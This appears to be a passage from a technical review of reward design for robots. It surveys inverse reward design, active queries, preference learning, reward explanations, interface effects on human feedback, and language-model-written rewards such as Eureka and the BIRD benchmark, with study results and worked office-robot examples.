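The biggest gap in the evidence is that participants copied a target route, so they didn't have to decide what the robot should do. Dividing the task doesn't make that decision easier. Ratner and colleagues planned to test the method "in the wild", but no such test seems to have been published, and it is unclear whether any robotics team uses the method.

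### Letting the software choose the questions

A posterior shows which weights are still uncertain, so software can use it to decide what to ask the designer next. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann and colleagues replace writing a reward with answering a series of questions. For each question, the designer picks the best of a few candidate rewards, as Alice did when she chose between two rewards that both ignored layovers.

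The software chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{H}[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[\text{answer} \mid r^*]\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and r* is the true reward. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the true reward were known.

Suppose two rewards are equally likely to be the true one, and Alice would pick the first candidate 90% of the time under one and 10% of the time under the other. The uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit, and it would be 0.47 bits if the true reward were known, so her answer is expected to give 0.53 bits of information about the true reward. If both candidates are equally good under either reward, she will pick at random, and her answer will give no information about which reward is true.

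Mindermann and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, an assistant chose among 100 flights described by 20 features. In the other, an agent moved around a small map with 20 hot or cold objects, and the reward determined which ones it should approach. After each of 20 questions, the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments.

Checking every possible set of candidates would take too long, so the software built each question by adding one candidate at a time, always the one that raised the information gain most. These questions did better than random questions and ordinary inverse reward design. They also did as well as the best questions from a search through 10,000 random ones, and that search took much longer to run.

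Another kind of question is closer to tuning with sliders. The software fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the remaining one, two or three. For the delivery robot, it might fix the penalty for using the lift at 4 and ask only for the penalty for close passes. The designer then wouldn't have to go back to one slider after changing the other, as in the lift example. In the simulations, questions about a single weight worked well, especially when the software chose both the weight to ask about and the values of the others.

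The questions can also be simpler than the reward the software has to learn. The software could infer a reward with hundreds of interactions between features from answers about plain weighted sums. But when its set of possible rewards contained only weighted sums, and so left out the true reward, its posterior became very narrow while its regret was still high. The designer can therefore treat a narrow posterior as a sign to stop only if the set of possible rewards includes the true one.

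Mindermann and colleagues left user studies for later, so it is unclear whether people would find the questions easier. Questions with more candidates reduced regret faster, but the simulation assumed that a person could judge a long list as accurately as a short one. Even two candidates can be hard to compare if both lead to bad behaviour. An office manager may not know whether a robot that blocks the lift is better than one that squeezes past five people.

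### Letting the software choose the environments

A designer with thousands of possible environments also has to decide which ones to look at. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed software that proposes environments where the current reward may fail. The process goes round in a loop:

1. The designer writes a reward for a few starting environments.
2. The software updates its posterior over the true reward.
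3. It takes a random sample of new environments and estimates how much the designer's next reward in each one would narrow the posterior.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward or writes a separate one for that environment.

Given the posterior from the two office buildings, a building where the right route changes at a penalty of 4 would be useful, because it separates 3 from 5. A building where the route changes at 20 would waste the designer's time, since all three possible penalties lead to the same route there.

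He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to move into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weights, covering features including speed, distance to other cars and the effort of steering and accelerating. There were about 274,000 possible starting layouts. Each comparison of 500 possible rewards in 64 layouts required the software to solve 32,000 planning problems and took four minutes.

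They compared this method with showing the designer random layouts and with showing the most "difficult" ones, where the other cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, the information-based method led to lower regret than either alternative, in both joint and independent design. The simulated designers also made more mistakes than the inference assumed, so the method can tolerate some error in its model of the designer. Closeness was a poor guide to where a reward would fail. In one nearly empty layout with two other cars, the reward made the car crash.

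Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution then designed rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred, so unlike the crowd workers, they had no target to copy. Each method had four rounds from each of three random starting points, making 36 designs across all the methods, but it isn't clear whether each expert made all 36. There was no true reward to compute regret from, so the researchers counted how often the car broke seven rules against behaviour such as crashing, leaving the road or accelerating too hard. Rewards from the information-based method led to the fewest violations on average.

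The experts also rated how the car behaved in each proposed layout before they revised the reward. The layouts proposed by the information-based method led to worse behaviour than the "difficult" layouts, including some drives that broke none of the seven rules. In several of these drives, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A company that searched only for rule violations would not have found these near misses.

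The experts ended up with better rewards, but the study didn't measure time or workload, so it doesn't show whether their work was easier. Fewer rounds would save work, but each round could be harder, because the software picks the cases in which the current reward is most likely to be wrong. *CRED* provides some related evidence. It also designs environments, for example by changing grass to gravel on a map, but it asks people to compare two trajectories instead of writing a reward. Participants reported lower mental workload than with earlier methods, but the environments may not be the reason, because *CRED* also changes how the software picks the trajectories.

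Showing people failures can help them notice missing features, which inference alone can't find. A designer who sees the car do something odd can add a feature, and He and Dragan's software then recomputes the posterior from all the earlier rewards. But the software chooses environments using only the features it already has, so without a feature for overnight flights, it would show Alice such a flight only by luck. The method also assumes that the environments available during development cover those where the system will later be used.

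### Showing the designer what the software inferred

A designer who writes five rewards and gets back a posterior needs a way to check the posterior. Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where its inferred reward is wrong. The robot can display its features and weights or demonstrate the behaviour they lead to. A full list of weights is the most complete explanation, but it may contain too many features to think about at once, and someone who understands every weight may still be unable to predict the resulting plan.

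In later experiments, reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many kinds of explanation. Rewards with more features led to higher workload and poorer understanding. Showing the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information also raised people's workload. The next best approach was to combine features into broader ones, such as "disturbing people" for noise, close passes and blocked doorways. With complex rewards, these summaries were associated with lower workload. Sanneman draws a similar conclusion in her thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), from a series of experiments, some of which gave people other tasks to do at the same time, and adds that the right way to group features depends on the person and the situation.

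Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured this trade-off more precisely. They gave people simplified maps of a reward, divided into one to eight regions, with more regions showing more detail. They measured a map's error by how badly it predicted the true reward. Participants then ranked the features by importance, planned the best route they could, and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The analysis covered 45 people for rewards on a grid and 45 for rewards based on colours.

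| Reward | Map error and correct ranking | Map error and quality of route | Detail and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, gradual changes | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, gradual changes | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, abrupt changes | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

These results are correlations. People understood the reward better when the map was more accurate, but the link between detail and workload was weaker. That link was significant for both the grid and the colours only when the researchers combined the two rewards in each and allowed for differences between people. With colours, a more accurate map didn't significantly improve participants' routes, which may be because they had to work out how the explanation applied to the route. On the grid, they saw the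 explanation on the same squares they had to cross.

People may also need more than one kind of display to understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 non-experts watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw which parts of the screen influenced the agent, another saw bars showing the different rewards it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanation.

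All these studies explained an agent whose reward or reward predictions were already available, with no uncertainty about what the designer wanted. There is more to explain in a posterior, because every weight has a range and the weights can depend on each other. Suppose a designer sends the robot on a five-minute detour to avoid a route with one close pass and one lift ride. This choice suggests that the two penalties add up to more than 5, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. A display that gives each penalty a range from 0 to 10 wouldn't show that they can't both be 1.

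If a robot plans with the average weights, as in the studies by Ratner and colleagues, the designer can at least read those weights as an ordinary list. In the office example, the designer would see from the list that one close pass is as bad as 3.3 extra minutes, but not how uncertain that number is.

He and Dragan's method could help with the uncertainty. The software could show the designer a building where 3 and 5 lead to different routes and ask which route is right, instead of displaying the whole posterior. The designer would see how the uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour and could resolve it by answering. Nobody seems to have tested whether designers who work this way also come to understand the reward better.

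## Is it easier to judge behaviour than to write a reward?

Choosing between two examples of behaviour is probably easier than writing a reward function, but the evidence is indirect. Each choice takes fairly little effort, but the total depends on how many choices the software needs, which has ranged from six to about a thousand. People's choices also depend on what the interface shows them.

### From choices to weights

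A preference query shows a person two or more trajectories and asks which is better. The person never states a weight. Instead, the software infers the weights from the answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry choice model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid w) = \frac{e^{R_w(A)}}{e^{R_w(A)} + e^{R_w(B)}}$$

R_w(A) is the return of trajectory A under the weights w. The person's choice depends only on the difference between the two returns. If the returns are equal, the person chooses at random. If A's return is 1 point higher, the person chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, 95% of the time. Inverse reward design models the designer's choice of a proxy in the same way.

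Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each minute, and the right penalty for a close pass is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 points. The software asks the office manager to choose between a 10-minute trip with one close pass and a 13-minute trip with none. The manager chooses the longer trip.

| Possible penalty | Probability before | Chance of choosing the longer trip | Probability after |
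|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The software calculates the last column by multiplying the two columns before it and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The average penalty rises from 3 to about 4. The probability of a penalty of 3 doesn't change, because both trips would then lose 13 points and the manager would be equally likely to choose either.

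The software then picks the question with the highest information gain, as Mindermann and colleagues did with questions about candidate rewards. The question about the 13-minute trip gives about 0.3 bits. A question about a 30-minute trip would give almost none, because the manager would refuse the detour under all three penalties. No question with two possible answers can give more than 1 bit, so the software always needs several questions.

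### How hard is one choice?

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared four ways of teaching a machine. Half of their 144 participants taught a simulated lunar lander, and the other half taught a program that captions images. Everyone used all four ways, with five questions for each.

| Type | Lander | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
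| Categorizing | Give one flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two flights | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of one flight with a slider | Mark the parts of the image that best justify a caption |

A preference query is a type of Sorting. Evaluating means picking out the best part of a single example. In both tasks, participants rated Evaluating more mentally demanding, more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use than each of the other three types. It also took the longest.

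Sorting wasn't the easiest type either. With the lander, it took longer than Showing or Categorizing, perhaps because people had to watch two videos. Participants were also less confident in their Sorting answers, and they rated Sorting as more demanding than Categorizing. When they ranked the four types by preference, Sorting came second to Showing with the lander and second to Categorizing with the images.

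Koppol and colleagues also measured workload with a second task, in which participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slow reactions were supposed to indicate a high workload. But with the images, people reacted fastest during Evaluating, the type they had rated as the most demanding. The researchers suggest that people spent longer on those questions and so had more opportunities to respond. The evidence against Evaluating therefore comes from people's ratings and the time they took.

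Flying the lander needed only four keys, so demonstrating a task may be much harder with a real robot. The study also didn't measure how much a machine could learn from each answer. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes little effort but conveys at most 1 bit, while a whole flight can convey much more.

### What people overlook when they demonstrate

Even an easy demonstration can leave out something important. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the distance to a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot may then learn to ignore that distance.

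The person may really not care about the laptop, or may have been unable to attend to it along with everything else. The researchers' model shows why the demonstrations can't settle this:

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here β_i is the person's attention to feature i. Because the model multiplies attention by weight, it predicts the same demonstrations for a laptop weight of 3 with no attention as for a weight of 0 with full attention.

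Their software looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had considered them. It then names the neglected feature, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

In a user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. They knew the robot should keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature to demonstrate.

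| Guidance | Change in reward | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better rewards than the other two conditions, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range between the worst and best test trajectories. Workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.48). Merker and colleagues point out that people had to push the same arm through the same movement whatever the robot had told them.

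The reward improved only because the software took into account which feature people had been told to focus on. It gave that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and the other features a low one. When it treated the new demonstrations like any others, the reward got worse by 0.017, about as much as with no guidance. When it used this weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

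People did respond to the explanation, though. They let the features that the robot hadn't named vary more, which suggests they were concentrating on the named one. When they only watched the robot's current behaviour, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. But they didn't all understand the explanation the same way. When asked about the distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as possible.

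### Asking about the neglected feature

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with preference queries. The software first edits the posterior from the original demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the features people attended to, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the queries with the highest information gain tend to be about them.

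In simulations with two tabletop tasks, the edited starting point gave rewards that were on average 13.0% better than the standard method's after five queries and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four queries in one of the 20 set-ups.

Twelve people then answered queries about the coffee task, ten with the laptop as the neglected feature and ten with the person. They did this under four conditions, with and without the edited starting point, and with and without an explanation that named the feature. The average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was:

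| | No explanation | Feature named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard starting point | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Edited starting point | 25.1 | 17.2 |

Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Naming the feature was the only one that lowered the workload (p = 0.002). The edited starting point made the questions more useful but no easier to answer. The conditions were favourable, because a simulated person had given the original demonstrations and the explanation always named the right feature.

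Naming one feature may make a question easier partly because it removes the trade-off. If the robot tells the office manager to focus on close passes, the manager will choose the 13-minute trip whether the right penalty is 1, 3 or 5. The answer confirms that close passes are bad, but gives almost no information about how many extra minutes the robot should take to avoid one. One participant in the coffee study wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

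The simulations showed the same problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward got worse again as the queries continued. With the standard starting point, robots that named the feature ended up with worse rewards than those that didn't. The software learned about the named feature but not how to balance it against the other features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention once the software has learned enough about the neglected feature, though they haven't tested when to do this.

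They also compared the workload of queries with that of the hand-guided demonstrations in their earlier study, using the conditions in which the robot named the feature. Each study had 12 participants. Physical demand was 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations, a significant difference. Overall workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for demonstrations, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.21). Without the physical scale, the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. So queries clearly save people from pushing a heavy arm, but there is little evidence that they save mental effort. People also did different amounts of work, answering 20 queries in one study and giving six demonstrations in the other.

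### How many questions does it take?

The number of questions people must answer depends largely on how much of the reward somebody has already specified. Participants in the coffee study answered only ten queries per task because the software already had a short list of features and needed to learn only the weight of each. A neural network that has to learn the reward without such a list can need hundreds of answers. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier team needed over 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to walk forward.

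Choosing more informative trajectories can reduce the number of queries. *CRED* draws several very different sets of weights from the posterior, works out the best trajectory for each, and shows the pair with the highest information gain. It also searches for environments in which the competing weights lead to different behaviour. In simulations, the learned reward became very accurate after about 4 queries for a lunar lander, 10 for a tabletop task and 16 for a delivery robot.

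Twenty-five people then answered six queries per task with each of three methods. One was CRED. The second showed random trajectories in random environments, and the third showed trajectories that followed the software's current average weights with some random variation. The table gives the medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the assigned one.

| | CRED | Random trajectories | Average weights |
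|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The differences in accuracy were significant, except between CRED and random trajectories on the tabletop. *CRED* doesn't state the range of its workload scale, so the order of the three scores is more informative than their size.

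An informative question can be a bad one to ask a person. In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories did about as well as CRED. The simulated user could calculate the return of any trajectory, however strange it looked. But real participants found the random trajectories, which didn't have to reach the destination, harder to interpret.

Another way to save time is to get several preferences from one decision. Kompatscher and colleagues arrange the robot's behaviours in clusters around a circular chart, somewhat like the map of behaviours in *Interactive Reward Tuning*. The person picks two groups, watches the clips, moves any that don't belong, and says which group is better. If the groups have five and eight members, the software records eight pairs.

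Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparisons to teach a simulated robot to hop forward. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each method.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

They also produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, though this partly reflects how the software counts them. Groups led to the better robot in seven of ten sessions, but if the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least this favourable to groups would occur about one time in six. Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim a significant difference in reward.

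Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful than the pair interface, but harder to use. The person who trained the study's best robot used groups, yet described ordinary pairs as "less cognitively demanding". The extra effort may be worthwhile when an expert can give an hour to the task. Pairs are probably the safer choice for crowd workers who do the task once, because the group interface takes practice.

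### Queries and weight setting

None of these studies compares preference queries with setting weights on the same task. Koppol and colleagues didn't include weight setting among their four types. Merker and colleagues compared queries with demonstrations, while *CRED* and the study of groups compared different kinds of query.

The closest evidence comes from Lunar Lander, where Soft-TAC's weights worked about as well as those tuned with the alignment score. But this can't show whether judging behaviour was easier than writing a reward, because there is no workload score for the expert who made the comparisons.

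Answering queries about behaviour is likely to be easier than writing a reward, because the person sees the behaviour before answering and never has to think about how the reward's weights interact.

On the other hand, a designer who already knows that one close pass is worth three minutes can write that down in seconds, while the software would need many choices to infer it. Queries also can't make up for a missing feature, such as overnight flights in Alice's case.

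A direct test would give the same features and the same assigned target to people judging behaviour and people writing a reward. It would then compare the time and workload each group needed to reach the same regret.

### When the interface changes the answer

The Bradley-Terry model in the office example assumes that people compare total rewards. This can go wrong when they see short clips instead of complete trips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a driving game in which each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

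Suppose the car starts ten moves from the goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first clip is better by total reward, but it leaves the car 13 moves from the goal. If there are no other coins, the car can then finish with at most 36 points, compared with 40 after the second clip.

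Many people would choose the second clip because the driver made better decisions. Software that assumes people compare totals would treat this choice as evidence that coins are bad. Another model assumes that people compare regret, or how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best possible ones. The first clip has a regret of 4 and the second has none. The two models rank complete trips the same way if the trips start from the same point and nothing happens by chance, so showing whole trips avoids the problem under those conditions.

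Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the software's model of how people choose. They taught all the participants how the game scores points, then showed some of them each clip's total reward while they chose, others its regret, and others neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use these numbers, but both groups that saw them made choices that fitted the displayed measure significantly better than the choices of people who saw neither. Software that assumed the matching model also tended to learn better rewards from these choices.

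This is useful if the displayed number is right, but in a real project nobody knows the true reward, so an interface could show only the software's current estimate. People might then confirm the estimate instead of correcting it, which is why Kompatscher and colleagues left predicted rewards out of their chart. Their interface still suggests which groups to compare, and the explanations in the coffee study also direct people's attention. If such an explanation named the wrong feature, people might answer an unimportant question instead of an important one.

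Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two methods that don't need the true reward during the queries. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings. Training people to calculate either total reward or regret brought their choices closer to the model they had been taught, but only the regret training also led to better learned rewards.

When participants moved to a different game, those trained to use total reward still followed it, but those trained to use regret showed no significant change and reported more trouble concentrating. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. Yet untrained people's judgements already fitted the regret model better than trained people's judgements fitted the total-reward model. It may therefore be less work to let people judge clips in their own way and have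 the software assume regret, although regret is harder to compute than total reward.

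## Can a language model take over the work?

A language model can write a reward function, including its weights, and on many test problems its rewards work better than the ones experts wrote. A person still has to describe the aim and judge whether the resulting behaviour is what they meant. That may be less work than writing a reward, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### How the loop works

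These tools automate the trial and error that most practitioners already use:

1. A person describes the task in words and supplies information about the environment, often its source code.
2. A language model writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
3. The software discards programs that don't run.
4. A learner trains a policy under each remaining reward.
5. The software scores the policies, using a test of success, a model that judges videos, or a person's choices.
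6. The software keeps the best reward. The language model revises it, using the score and a record of how each term changed during training, and the loop returns to step 3.

In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the language model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. All eight ran without errors, but after a million training steps with each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The software kept the best reward for revision, whereas someone who had asked a chatbot for a single reward might have got the worst.

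A poor reward is hard to spot before training. In another experiment, the researchers required each reward to score an expert's demonstration above random behaviour, but none of about 600 candidates failed this check. A full search in their study therefore trains 40 policies, in five rounds of eight.

### Eureka and the need for a score

The loop goes back to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4, a model long since surpassed. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka outperformed experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, though their detailed results suggest that this figure includes ties. Eureka could also try up to 400 rewards per task and keep the highest-scoring one, while the experts had supplied one finished reward. On the other hand, the learner's settings suited the experts' rewards.

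A person has to supply Eureka with a score for the finished behaviour. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who could write a good score could write a good reward just as easily. This may be true for driving, one of the tasks studied in the paper, but it is less convincing for tasks with a clear end. It is easy to test whether a charger is in its socket, but a robot rewarded only for plugging it in has almost nothing to learn from until it succeeds by luck.

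Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on 12 tabletop tasks. Robots rewarded only for success completed the tasks 17% of the time, compared with 74% for robots trained on detailed rewards written by people and 87% for those trained on Eureka's rewards. So a language model can turn a simple test of success into a reward a robot can learn from. But the test may leave out how the robot should reach the goal. In another task, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package gently to a target, but under Eureka's reward it threw the package there.

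### Which parts of the loop help?

Researchers have proposed many versions of this loop, usually with different language models and learners. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a benchmark called BIRD to compare six methods under matched conditions, on up to 21 robot control tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods performed about equally well.

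None of the six had a person in the loop. In the original REvolve, people choose between videos of 30 to 40 seconds and tick what needs improving, but the BIRD researchers replaced these choices with an automatic score. Their ranking therefore doesn't show which method works best with people.

They also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
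- summarising the results for the language model
- scoring rewards by task success
- giving the language model the last four turns of the conversation

With 30 choices, one could easily look helpful by chance. Still, there is little reason to prefer a complicated tool. Two new methods, built by adding a few mostly simple choices to an existing one, ranked first and second overall, even when the ranking excluded the tasks used to develop them.

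Later rounds of revision helped less and less. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the researchers think the language model was mainly retuning the coefficients. In a separate test with a budget of 16 rewards, results were similar on seven of ten Meta-World tasks whether the language model wrote all 16 at once or spread them over several rounds of revision. On the other three, writing them all at once worked worst, so feedback can help when a task is still difficult.

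The revised rewards also didn't move closer to the benchmark's own. Over five rounds, the distance between the two fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. This isn't necessarily a problem, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. But it means the final weights shouldn't be read as trade-offs that a person chose.

### Describing the aim

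An office manager could ask a language model to write a reward function for a robot that delivers parcels quickly without disturbing people. This description doesn't include how many minutes of delay are as bad as one close pass, so the language model has to choose a number. As with a hand-written weight, people may not notice that the number is wrong until the robot is used in another building. The manager could add that one close pass is as bad as three minutes of delay, but would first have to do the hard part of working that out.

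Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which features matter but less good at turning them into a reward. When Eureka started from an expert's reward, even a poor one, the result was better than what either Eureka or the expert produced alone. This supports letting the language model tune weights that only help the robot learn, but not letting it decide how much disturbance is acceptable.

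Longer tasks need longer descriptions. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz et al., 2026) describes a robot that carries apples and eggs to a sink. The robot should alternate between the two and keep away from a stool only while handling eggs. An ordinary reward can't express the alternation, because the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last.

Their method has the language model write two rewards. One is for choosing the next subtask and takes the previous subtask into account. The other is for how the robot carries out the current subtask, so it can penalise going near the stool only during an egg delivery. Adding the last delivered item to the state would also make alternation possible, but somebody would have to notice that it was missing.

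In a user study, 30 people recruited online rated from 1 to 5 how well videos of two other tasks matched a written specification. Half watched a rescue robot that was supposed to deliver all supplies of one type before starting another, and to avoid danger zones while carrying them. The other half watched a robot cook that was supposed to chop vegetables in a given order.

| What people rated | Ordinary reward | Two-part reward |
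|---|---|---|
| Rescue: one type at a time | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue: overall match | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Cooking: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Participants didn't write the specifications, so the study can't show how hard they are to write. For the two-part reward, the researchers separated the instructions about what to do next from those about how to do it, whereas the ordinary reward came from one combined description. They also defined the subtasks in advance. A person using the method would have to do both.

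The language model's output also needed checking. Even among rescue policies that completed the task under the two-part reward, only 54% got a perfect rating from every participant on the whole specification.

### Judging the behaviour

Lee and colleagues use a model that can interpret video to do some of the checking. In the package task, it detected that the robot was leaning against the box instead of pushing it with its hands. The software then changed the reward so that forward movement counted only when both hands were on the box. Across four humanoid tasks, the resulting behaviour matched the instructions better than Eureka's (0.70 versus 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1). But another AI model gave these ratings, so they don't show whether people would agree.

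The BIRD researchers checked their results with human ratings on a small scale. Two of them scored 257 clips for whether the robot completed the task and, in most cases, whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way the rater expected. Their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness.

These correlations come from only 24 and 17 clips that both people rated. By a rough calculation, the true correlation for naturalness could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. The raters also gave the same score more often for naturalness (53%) than for completion (42%). People may plausibly disagree more about how a robot should do a task than about whether it succeeded, but this study is weak evidence for that.

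A policy can complete a task without doing it as intended, though. The raters scored 75 clips highly for completion but rated 11 of them (15%) as unnatural. The benchmark's own scores don't always reflect this difference either. Nine humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers earned similar rewards with scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place.

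Some failures don't show up on video. In one task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A person watching the video couldn't see the force, so they would have to think of asking for a measurement. This resembles Alice's problem with overnight flights, except that the information is missing from the check rather than from the reward.

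The raters' completion scores correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, where it is easy to see whether a button is down. The correlation was only 0.36 on the assistive tasks, including scratching. Raters tended to give higher scores than the benchmark on these tasks because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target.

Having a model judge the videos doesn't solve this. On poor policies, Claude Opus 5's scores were about as close to the benchmark's as the human raters' were, but on good ones its average error nearly doubled to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips. A designer who uses a model as judge should therefore still check the best policies, since they are the most likely to be used.

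### Does the work shrink or move?

A language model clearly reduces the typing and tuning. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with people's choices. In each of five rounds, the person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. At the end, they pick the best of the five winners. The researchers count this as 49 comparisons. In simulations, older methods that learn a reward from comparisons needed over 30 times as many to do as well.

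But the number of comparisons is a poor measure of effort. The person makes only 11 choices, yet has to watch 30 videos and wait for training between rounds. The simulated user also picked winners by task score, which avoided the difficulty a person might have in deciding what good behaviour was.

No published study seems to have measured the workload of people who write rewards with a language model. *RoboCritics* (2026) comes close, because it gave the NASA-TLX questionnaire to people who programmed a robot through a chat window. However, they wrote ordinary programs instead of rewards, and the study compared chatting with and without automatic safety checks. It had no group that programmed by hand.

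*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compared three ways of editing in a tool called cartokit: typing instructions, manipulating things directly on the screen, and doing both. Participants' workload was markedly higher when they could only type than when they could do both. Adding typed instructions to direct manipulation made no significant difference to workload.

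If the same is true of rewards, replacing sliders with a chat window could make the designer's work harder. An interface with both would let the office manager describe the task in words and then set the penalty for a close pass with a slider. The language model could write the code and tune the terms that help the robot learn, while the manager would still decide how many minutes a close pass is worth.

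For now, much of the work seems likely to move from writing reward functions to checking them. If the task is pressing a button, success is obvious and mistakes do little harm, so checking takes a few seconds and the person saves a lot of effort. For a robot that touches patients, someone has to decide what to measure, test the policy in many situations and look for harms that don't show up on video. This checking could take longer than writing the reward did.
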